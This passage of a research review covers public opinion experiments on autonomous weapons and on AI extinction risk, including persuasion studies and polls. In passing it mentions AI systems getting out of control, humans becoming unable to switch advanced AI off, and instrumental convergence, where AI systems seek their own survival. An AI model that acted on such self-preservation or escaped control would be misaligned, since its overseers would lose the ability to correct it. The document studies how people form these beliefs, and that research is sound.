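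Both drones would keep UN troops out of danger, so the wish to protect soldiers gave no reason to prefer one over the other. But either could mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups and varied what each group read about this risk, presenting the information as data from earlier operations. Everyone then chose a drone. Those who answered "neither" had to pick one anyway.

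| Group | What people read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No data | 16 of 216 (7%) |
| Equal risk | Both drones make this mistake equally often | 28 of 202 (14%) |
| Equal risk and responsibility | The same, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | 31 of 189 (16%) |
| Unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone makes it somewhat more often | 117 of 188 (62%) |
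| Highly unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone makes it much more often | 137 of 204 (67%) |

The researchers give their results as odds ratios, and the counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit both those ratios and the sizes of the groups. In the control group, 16 people chose the autonomous drone and 200 the other one, which makes the odds 0.08. In the equal-risk group the odds were 28 to 174, or 0.16, so the odds ratio is 2.0. The next step, from equal risk to unequal risk, has an odds ratio of 10.2, and the last one has an odds ratio of 1.2. (Starting from a rounded 7% and multiplying the odds gives slightly lower shares for the other groups, of 13%, 61% and 66%.)

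Telling people that the risks were unequal rather than equal raised the share who chose the autonomous drone from 14% to 62%.

The other two steps are much less certain. The rise from 7% to 14% was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population or left out people who had misremembered the figures. The rise from 62% to 67% could easily be due to chance. People apparently cared which drone was safer but paid little attention to how much safer. If they had been weighing expected civilian deaths, a large difference in risk should have persuaded clearly more of them than a small one.

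Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz doesn't apply to this result, because people who switched to the autonomous drone to reduce civilian deaths weren't setting aside their moral views for military advantage. Many of them may have believed all along that the commander should use whichever drone is less likely to kill the wrong people, and only needed to learn which one that was.

The 7% doesn't necessarily contradict the 38% who supported autonomous weapons in Horowitz's control group. Horowitz asked whether people supported the weapons, while Rosendorf and his colleagues offered a human-operated drone that could do the same job. People who would accept an autonomous weapon if they had to could still prefer the alternative. The 67% is also hard to compare with a poll, because some of those people may oppose both drones and have picked the one that seemed less bad.

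The shift would probably be smaller outside a survey. The text gave people a strong argument for the autonomous drone and none against it, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. People also had little reason to doubt the data, because the data were part of a story. In a real war, the figures would come from a military or a manufacturer with an interest in the result, and critics would dispute them. The experiment shows how much people's choice depends on what they believe about errors, and that belief is easier to change in a story than in real life.

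### What people believe about errors

To find out what people assume without data, the researchers showed the control version to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, they put the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. In the control group, most people who explained why they chose the remote-controlled drone also mentioned mistakes. One wrote that a real person could probably tell innocent civilians from the "bad guys" more reliably.

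In the equal-risk group, which was told that the autonomous and human-piloted drones were equally accurate, 86% still chose the human pilot, compared with 93% in the control group. If people rejected autonomous drones mainly because they expected more errors from them, this information should have removed most of the aversion. *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggests, though, that expected errors may be one of the main reasons.

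In the survey of 300 people, the more favourably people rated the autonomous drone's accuracy, the more likely they were to choose it. The odds ratio was 1.036, apparently for each percentage point of difference, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9 over the 18 points between the two average estimates. In the experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0. The two methods therefore give similar estimates of the effect of expecting extra errors, and in both cases that expectation accounts for only a small part of the aversion.

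By the same arithmetic, multiplying the odds by 10.2 would take a difference of about 66 points, but the researchers did it with a modest one. People may trust data from earlier operations more than their own guesses, or they may have felt that the data left only one defensible answer. The results also fit a simple rule of preferring the human unless the machine is known to be better. Nearly everyone seems to prefer a human pilot by default, and more than half of them gave up that preference for a small gain in safety.

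A third of the people in the last group (67 of 204) chose the human pilot even though they had read that this would put civilians at much greater risk. Some of them probably object to autonomous killing however well it works. Others may have distrusted the data or read them carelessly.

### Accountability and human dignity

The experiment also tested whether a promise of accountability would ease the worry that nobody would answer for a wrongful death. A third group read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would answer for unlawful deaths. In this group, 16% chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% of those who had read only that the risks were equal. The difference was not significant in this experiment or in a second, larger survey.

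This could mean that people don't care about accountability, or that the promise didn't convince them. The second survey, of 1,037 Americans, shows that it didn't. People who had read about the accountable officers were no more likely than others to think that somebody could be held responsible for what autonomous drones did. Because the treatment didn't change this belief, it can't show what would happen if the belief changed.

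Other results from *Algorithmic Aversion?* make it more likely that the belief itself has little influence. In the second survey, 57% thought that legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same of moral responsibility. Those people were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who saw no difference. When the control group explained their choices in their own words, only 8 of the 216 mentioned responsibility. Few people think of this objection themselves, but many agree with it when they see it on a list, as in the 2020 Ipsos poll, where 53% of opponents said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

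The evidence on dignity is weaker because the researchers did not randomise anything. A month later, they asked the same participants how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also asked whether a machine that carried out executions in prisons by itself would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. They calculated a score for each person from the three answers.

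People with higher scores were somewhat less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, though the link was not statistically significant after weighting. It may partly reflect overlap between the questions, since believing that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as preferring the human pilot. The link disappeared in the two groups where the autonomous drone was safer, so people who cared about dignity seem to have set that concern aside when the autonomous drone would spare civilian lives.

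In the larger survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human-piloted drone and being killed by one controlled by a computer program. But 41% thought that being killed by a program was less ethical, and these people preferred the human pilot more often. Many people therefore object morally to autonomous killing, but "dignity" doesn't describe their objection well. Nobody who explained their choice used the word. They wrote that humans have compassion, or that killing, if it has to happen, should be done by humans.

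### Moral views that depend on results

Researchers often assume that a moral objection will outlast improvements in the technology, and that only practical objections will give way. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, keep these two things apart. They ask whether people hold their view as a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent nature or the results of using it. This gives four kinds of reasoning:

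| | Concerned with what the weapon is | Concerned with what the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | "It is wrong for a machine to decide who dies" | "It is wrong to use the weapon that kills more civilians" |
| No moral conviction | "I don't like the idea of robots at war" | "It probably won't work as well as a pilot" |

The quotations are invented examples. Someone who gives the answer at the top right has a moral conviction but should still change sides if autonomous weapons turn out to kill fewer civilians, whereas someone who gives the answer at the top left should not change sides.

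Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme with two surveys from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents differed in their reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on whether civilians would be protected. These results bear out both Carpenter's claim that much of the opposition is moral and Horowitz's claim that some of it depends on circumstances. They also show that a view can be both moral and dependent on circumstances, which was part of what the two disagreed about.

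Rosendorf and his colleagues warn that people who oppose autonomous weapons because of errors may support them if errors become rare. They advise campaigners to combine arguments about errors with moral arguments against automated killing. The experiment partly supports the warning, but it didn't test the advice, because no participant read a moral argument against autonomous weapons.

### Other countries and other military uses

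Nearly all of these experiments used American participants, and the drone experiment used a terrorist target, which might make people more willing to accept any weapon. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy had no significant effect, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* by Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work.

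The second result removes a serious doubt about the 2022 experiment by showing that its large shift did not depend on the target being Boko Haram. It doesn't contradict the finding that support rises when adversaries have autonomous weapons, because the researchers varied whether the enemy was a state or a terrorist group, and either may lack such weapons.

Overall, Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than those in the other three countries did. In a 2018 Ipsos poll, by contrast, support was lower in China (32%) than in Brazil (36%). The two studies asked different questions years apart, so national levels of support may be less stable than the way people respond to evidence about errors.

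Autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI, and people judge the others much less harshly. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. They asked about six uses, three in which the AI was involved in killing and three in which it was not. Within each set, the AI advised humans, acted under human control or acted alone. In every country, people were least willing to accept an AI that used lethal force on its own.

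Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people rejected machines that make life-and-death decisions on principle. Those who did were less supportive of fully autonomous killing, but their objection did little to predict their views on the other uses. Someone can thus reject a machine that chooses its own targets and still accept one that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Campaigns against "killer robots" may do little to turn people against the second kind, which armies already use.

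The best predictor of support across the six uses was whether people thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Most people know AI from chatbots and other everyday products, so these may affect their opinion of AI in war. The survey can't show this directly, because it didn't test whether changing people's views of AI would change their support for military uses. Some people may view both favourably because they are keen on technology in general.

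Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them regard it as a strategic necessity. If AI is dangerous, they may not want only their enemies to have it. Some people may also give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, which would make perceived risks, perceived benefits and support correlate without any reasoning about strategy.

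Warning people about the dangers of AI could increase support for military AI among those who respond by worrying about rivals. An experiment could test this by giving the warning to a random half of respondents.

### Opinion during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) outlines a public dispute over autonomous weapons in late February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

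Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely for reasons that better technology could remove. In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the chief executive wrote that the weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today", and that the company had offered to help make such systems more reliable. The Pentagon denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both sides could therefore claim to agree with the public that humans should control lethal force.

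Most of the public agreed with that principle. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 American adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. In that poll, 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. In a second Morning Consult poll in early March, 75% agreed that such decisions should involve meaningful human judgment. Rocco (2026) reports this figure in *New Poll* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants limits on military AI.

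However, agreement with one appealing statement is a weak test of opinion, and party differences appeared when the questions involved a choice. In the February poll, 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. When Republicans had to choose between two arguments, 48% said that the United States must develop the weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, and 34% said that the weapons should be banned as too dangerous and unethical.

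Democrats and Republicans were much further apart on the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth. From 8 to 12 March, Change Research described both positions to 1,541 registered voters and asked which side they took. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

The Republicans who sided with Hegseth had not necessarily changed their minds about autonomous weapons. They could want a human to approve every strike and still think that a contractor has no right to set the military's rules. The question also named a member of Trump's cabinet, which may have led people to answer as supporters or opponents of the administration. A poll that left all names out of the question for a random half of its respondents could separate these explanations.

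Despite the quarrel and great progress in AI, there is little sign that Americans' basic attitude to the weapons has changed. About 26% supported them in Carpenter's 2013 survey. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* later reported support of around 30%, and 41% among people under 35. Ipsos found 24% in 2018, and Morning Consult found 21% in favour of developing and deploying them in February 2026. The four questions differed, which could hide small changes, but a large shift would probably have shown.

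One reason may be that few people have heard much about military AI. In the February poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. The war with Iran, in which the United States used AI on a large scale to help select targets, seems to have made little difference. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) describes a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, which found that only 8% of Americans had heard a lot about this use of AI and about four in ten had heard nothing.

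Even people who follow the subject rarely learn how a machine's performance compares with a human's, a comparison that mattered greatly in the drone experiment. Mother Jones cites reports that Claude's target selection is about 60% accurate in good conditions and 30% accurate in bad weather, but gives no figure for human analysts doing the same work. Readers who learn only that the machine makes mistakes are in much the same position as the experiment's control group, 93% of whom chose the human pilot.

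## Experiments with news and arguments about human extinction

In the drone experiment, learning how often each machine made mistakes changed people's choices. Nobody has such data on human extinction, so researchers have tried to change beliefs about it with news stories, videos and arguments. These usually have some effect, but a much smaller one than the error rates had.

### Headlines and the distraction hypothesis

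Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It consisted of three survey experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, meaning possible human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, another about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

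The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.28 could mean that 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest didn't change. In June the researchers also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests. They had put 69 hypotheses on record before collecting the data, and with so many tests some would come out significant by chance.

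It is less clear that people came to see extinction as more probable. The capability question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who had just read an alarming headline might give a higher rating for what AI could do without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. But the effects on existential risk that they report in the text of the article are all for capability.

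They also tested what they call the distraction hypothesis. Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in 2023 that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, and that this suits technology companies. If the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about present harms than people who have read nothing. The table shows how far the extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms.

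| What people rated | Study | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |

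Six of the seven estimates are positive, contrary to the hypothesis, although only the first is statistically reliable. The one negative estimate was not repeated in the larger study a month later. Hoes and Gilardi therefore conclude that extinction news does not systematically distract people from present harms. The starting ratings support this conclusion because they had plenty of room to fall. In June, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

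Ratings are a limited test of distraction, though, because a person can rate both kinds of danger nine out of ten, while newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time and must choose between them. Asking people about biased software also reminds them of it, so the survey can't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted. Rankings are a better test because they force people to choose, and the first two studies included some. Hoes and Gilardi say that present harms remained people's top priorities even after the extinction headlines. This is good evidence that readers don't replace one worry with the other, but a critic could still argue that talk of extinction distracts editors, funders and politicians.

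Participants also read the headlines only once and answered in the same sitting. A year of such headlines might have a larger effect, or readers might get used to them. Because the control group read nothing, part of the shift may come from reading anything about AI. In February, the extinction headlines raised ratings for present harms almost two thirds as much as ratings for existential ones, which suggests that people came to see AI in general as more powerful or more menacing.

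### Longer texts and different tones

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think differently about AI after reading descriptions that make it sound human. Extinction was not their main subject. Their 800 main participants, all living in the United States, read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, which is much more text than five headlines. Half of the texts used humanlike wording, for example about how models "think", and half avoided it.

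The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so this is positive evidence that any immediate effect is small. The result is consistent with Carpenter's finding that the phrase "killer robots" did not noticeably increase opposition to autonomous weapons.

To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave another 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. The packet had a substantial effect on the views of the 97 who passed the reading test. The researchers asked about matters such as whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off, but did not ask for a probability of extinction. Still, the experiment shows that changing the message can affect people's views even when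 changing the vocabulary does not.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment on how frightening such messages should be, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three warned that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

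The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people against 6. The odds ratio of almost 5 makes a difference of seven percentage points sound large. The article also cut the share who called the risk extremely low to a third of that in the control group, so it affected sceptics as well as people who were already worried.

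Participants found the frightening article less credible than the others, which seems to have weakened its effect. Johanna concludes that fear was the main cause of the change. The experiment can't establish this, because it randomised the articles and not the emotions, and people who already thought the risk was high may have felt more afraid while reading. One commenter also pointed out that each tone had only one article, so some other difference between the texts might explain the results. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

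### Estimates before and after a warning

Other researchers have asked people to estimate the probability of human extinction before and after showing them something alarming. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory did this with 350 Americans, showing each of seven articles and videos to a different group of 50. Participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in average probability of extinction | Rise in average concern |
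|---|---|---|
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for AI development to stop | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN on Stuart Russell's case for a pause | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC on Gary Marcus's case for a pause | 9 points | 1.3 |
| The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 4 points | 1.3 |
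| Fox News article on a warning from an AI "godfather" | 4 points | 0.9 |

Concern and the estimated probability of extinction both rose after every item, but not always in proportion. The articles in Time raised concern equally, while Yudkowsky's raised the estimated probability nearly three times as much. People can evidently become more worried about a danger without thinking it much more likely. The ranking of the items is unreliable, however, because with 50 people per item, one participant who moves from 10% to 90% raises the average by 1.6 percentage points. The Existential Risk Observatory suspected that a few very high answers had caused some of the rises, because the median had moved much less.

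The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing anything in between. Participants could also easily guess why they were being asked the same question again after a warning, so demand effects could account for part of the rise. These effects are an even greater worry in a pilot study by Wilson, who reports that 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. If participants were judging for themselves how much their concern had changed, some may have overstated the change to be polite.

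Arguments alone had much less effect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports what its authors call a casual survey. In its main round, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. Of these people, 65% repeated their first answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

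If people had been as likely to lower their estimates as to raise them, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would still occur six or seven times in a hundred, so the arguments may have had no effect. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it among the three most compelling, and it raised estimates more than two of the serious arguments did. Some participants may have given a high rating to anything that the survey introduced as an argument for a threat to humanity.

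People's estimates shifted more, both up and down, when they answered with a slider than when they chose from buttons with ranges such as "1–5%", probably because it is hard to hit the same number on a slider twice. Their first estimates were also substantially lower with the buttons. A pollster could therefore change how fearful or fickle the public appears by changing the answer format.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the 40 participants in that round, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. In later rounds, without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Opinion sampling predicts roughly this pattern, since the last thing people read in the earlier round was a reason not to worry. But the pattern doesn't rule out belief revision, because someone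 who learns that a claim has good replies should become less confident in it. One commenter suggested adding an answer to each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, that would favour opinion sampling, especially if the answers were weak.

### Whether experts are harder to move

AI experts may hold firmer views than the public because they have thought more about the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short texts.

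Three of the readings were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about technologies other than AI; and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-term scenario. As a baseline, some participants read a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Experts found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the readings changed their views significantly, though there was a slight trend towards more concern.

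Field interprets this as resistance from people with coherent worldviews, some of whom see AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. The sample was too small to show that, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Even if experts repeat their answers quite consistently, the margin of error for comparing two such groups is around 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment moved the public by 0.28, so experts could have moved as much without Field detecting it.

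The experts had not necessarily heard the arguments before, either. Almost two thirds knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew more about such ideas tended to be more concerned, which may be because learning about them made people worry or because worried people read more about them. Only about a tenth of those Field emailed took part, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

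### Closer dates and conversations with chatbots

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on whether warnings about job losses from AI have more effect when the danger seems closer. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a text saying that experts expected AI to replace many workers by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. People who read the earlier dates were generally no more worried about job losses than those who read 2060.

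People who read any of the three texts were on average more concerned about unemployment than the control group. Menon's statement in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* that the results suggest beliefs about automation are "stubborn" is therefore only partly right. The forecast changed participants' beliefs regardless of the date it gave. They may have doubted the precise years or cared only about whether the change was coming. A similar experiment on extinction could turn out differently, since many of today's adults expect to die before a disaster in 2060 would happen.

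Everyone in these experiments read a fixed text, whereas a chatbot can answer people's objections. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average in experiments with more than 2,000 people, and the change was still there two months later. Those chatbots argued against a belief that people already held. Persuading people to adopt a new and frightening belief about the future may be harder, and the facts are much less settled.

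*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that campaigners built to argue that AI could cause extinction. Users rate how far it changed their minds, up to "completely changed my mind". These ratings are weak evidence of persuasion because the people who choose to talk to such a chatbot may be unusually open to its message, as its makers concede, and some users who were already convinced gave it a zero. A proper test would randomly assign people to this chatbot or to one that talks about something else, then ask both groups some weeks later to estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction. No such experiment on extinction appears to exist.

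People may also ask a chatbot how large the risk is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models this question, worded to cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who answered the same question had a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so a user could easily mistake the models' agreement for a consensus among experts.

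Kauk did not test whether these answers influence anyone. If people adopted them, the main result might be more uniform opinions. Before reading any argument, AI Impacts' participants gave a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. Adopting an answer of 10% would barely change the median participant's estimate, but it would lower the very high estimates that pull up the average.

### How the shifts compare

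One way to compare the studies is to divide each average rise by the range of its answer scale. A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of four points, so a rise of 0.28 points is 7% of that range.

| Study | Material | Comparison | Measure | Rise as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | Five headlines | People who read none | Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 7% |
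| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Five headlines | People who read none | The same (1 to 5) | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Five headlines | People who read none | The same (1 to 10) | 3% |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Same people beforehand | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | 1% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | Same people beforehand | Probability of extinction | 4–11% |
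| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | Same people beforehand | Concern (0 to 10) | 7–15% |

The Existential Risk Observatory's figures are the highest, and its design does the least to rule out other influences. But AI Impacts also asked the same people twice and found hardly any change, so asking twice does not by itself produce a large rise. Full articles and videos may persuade better than short arguments, or people may have been easier to alarm in the spring of 2023, when the subject was newer to them. On most items, the concern of the Observatory's participants changed more than their probability estimates, so some of the differences in the table probably reflect what researchers chose to measure.

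None of these studies asked people about extinction again after days or weeks, so they can't show whether the shifts lasted.

The figures also depend on people's initial beliefs. Someone who already gives the highest rating can't go higher, and someone at 95% can rise only five points. If many participants begin near the top, the average will rise little even when the message persuades everyone else. Bayes' rule also implies that equally strong evidence raises a belief near 90% by fewer percentage points than one near 50%.

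A warning about extinction can reassure people who already think the risk is high. Of AI Impacts' eleven arguments, the appeal to expert opinion raised estimates the least, less even than the argument about music. It gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. More than half of the participants had probably started with a higher estimate, so those among them who trusted the experts had good reason to lower theirs.

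## Talks, discussions and forecasting tournaments about extinction risk

Most participants in the experiments on headlines and arguments spent only a few minutes reading. An hour-long talk or weeks of debate gives people time to follow the case for extinction risk and raise objections. If people doubt the danger mainly because they have never heard the full case, spending longer on it should change their estimates more. At a Harvard talk, many newcomers raised their estimates, but most people who knew the arguments well did not. In two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, months of discussion barely brought worried and unworried participants closer together.

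### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

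*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

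The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 attendees, 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more their estimates tended to rise:

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
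| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The one remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before and also gave a higher estimate afterwards.

The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, who lowered their estimates by an average of about 20 points. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but two people could easily both have lowered their estimates by chance.

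### How much of the rise the talk caused

There is no comparison group, because everyone who answered the survey twice attended the talk. Some people change their answers whenever researchers ask twice, but if those changes were random, about as many would go down as up, and a split of 29 to 6 would be very unlikely.

Kestin and Soares express this as a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, comparing a model in which 83% of changes go up with one in which half do. The ratio somewhat overstates the evidence because they took the 83% from the same data. It shows that people's answers rose more often than chance would explain, but not why.

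In AI Impacts' survey on short written arguments, 35% of participants changed their estimates, and about four raised them for every three who lowered them. After an hour-long event at Harvard, 39% changed theirs, and nearly five raised them for each one who lowered them. The event seems to have changed only slightly more people's answers than the short texts did, but it raised them much more consistently. The comparison is rough because the Harvard survey used wide ranges, which can hide small changes.

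The ranges can also exaggerate or hide change. Someone who moves from 39% to 41% crosses into a new range and counts as having risen 20 points, while someone who moves from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged. Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which means that the middle answer moved up by only one range. The 6.4-point rise in the average gives a better idea of the change.

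Social pressure may account for some of the rise. Attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker whose book title states his opinion, so they knew which answer he favored. The survey's anonymity should have reduced the pressure, but attendees may also have raised their answers to feel that they had listened with an open mind. Newcomers may be more prone to this than experts, so the differences in the table don't rule it out.

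The measure of familiarity is also weak because Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had already heard. People might have underestimated their prior knowledge if they had just learned a lot, or overestimated it if they had heard nothing new. Part of the link between familiarity and movement could therefore arise even if prior knowledge had no effect.

Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, with the share who were very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of belief revision. But opinion sampling can also explain it, because people who have just heard many reasons for one side may temporarily feel surer of it. Kestin and Soares did not survey attendees again later.

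Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite. Self-selection explains why the audience's estimates started so high, but not by itself why they rose during the evening. The rise may be larger than it would be elsewhere, if people who come to hear a warning are more open to it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the average rise is too high.

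Both surveys told respondents to assume unimpeded development, so that assumption can't explain the rise either. But it means that 56.9% is the audience's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if development is unimpeded, not of the overall risk. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still put the overall risk at 10%. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023 without the assumption, their average was 16.2%.

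Soares co-wrote the paper, gave the talk and had a book to promote, and his co-author moderated the event. They list self-selection, social pressure and the wide ranges among the limitations, but not the missing comparison group or Soares's interest in the result. They did publish the result for the experts, which is unfavorable to his argument. Independent researchers could repeat the study at another event and have a random half of the audience answer the second survey before the talk instead of after it.

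### Four months of paid persuasion

Ten self-described experts are too few to show whether well-informed people resist persuasion, and Field's reading experiment with experts was also too small. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events up to two years ahead.

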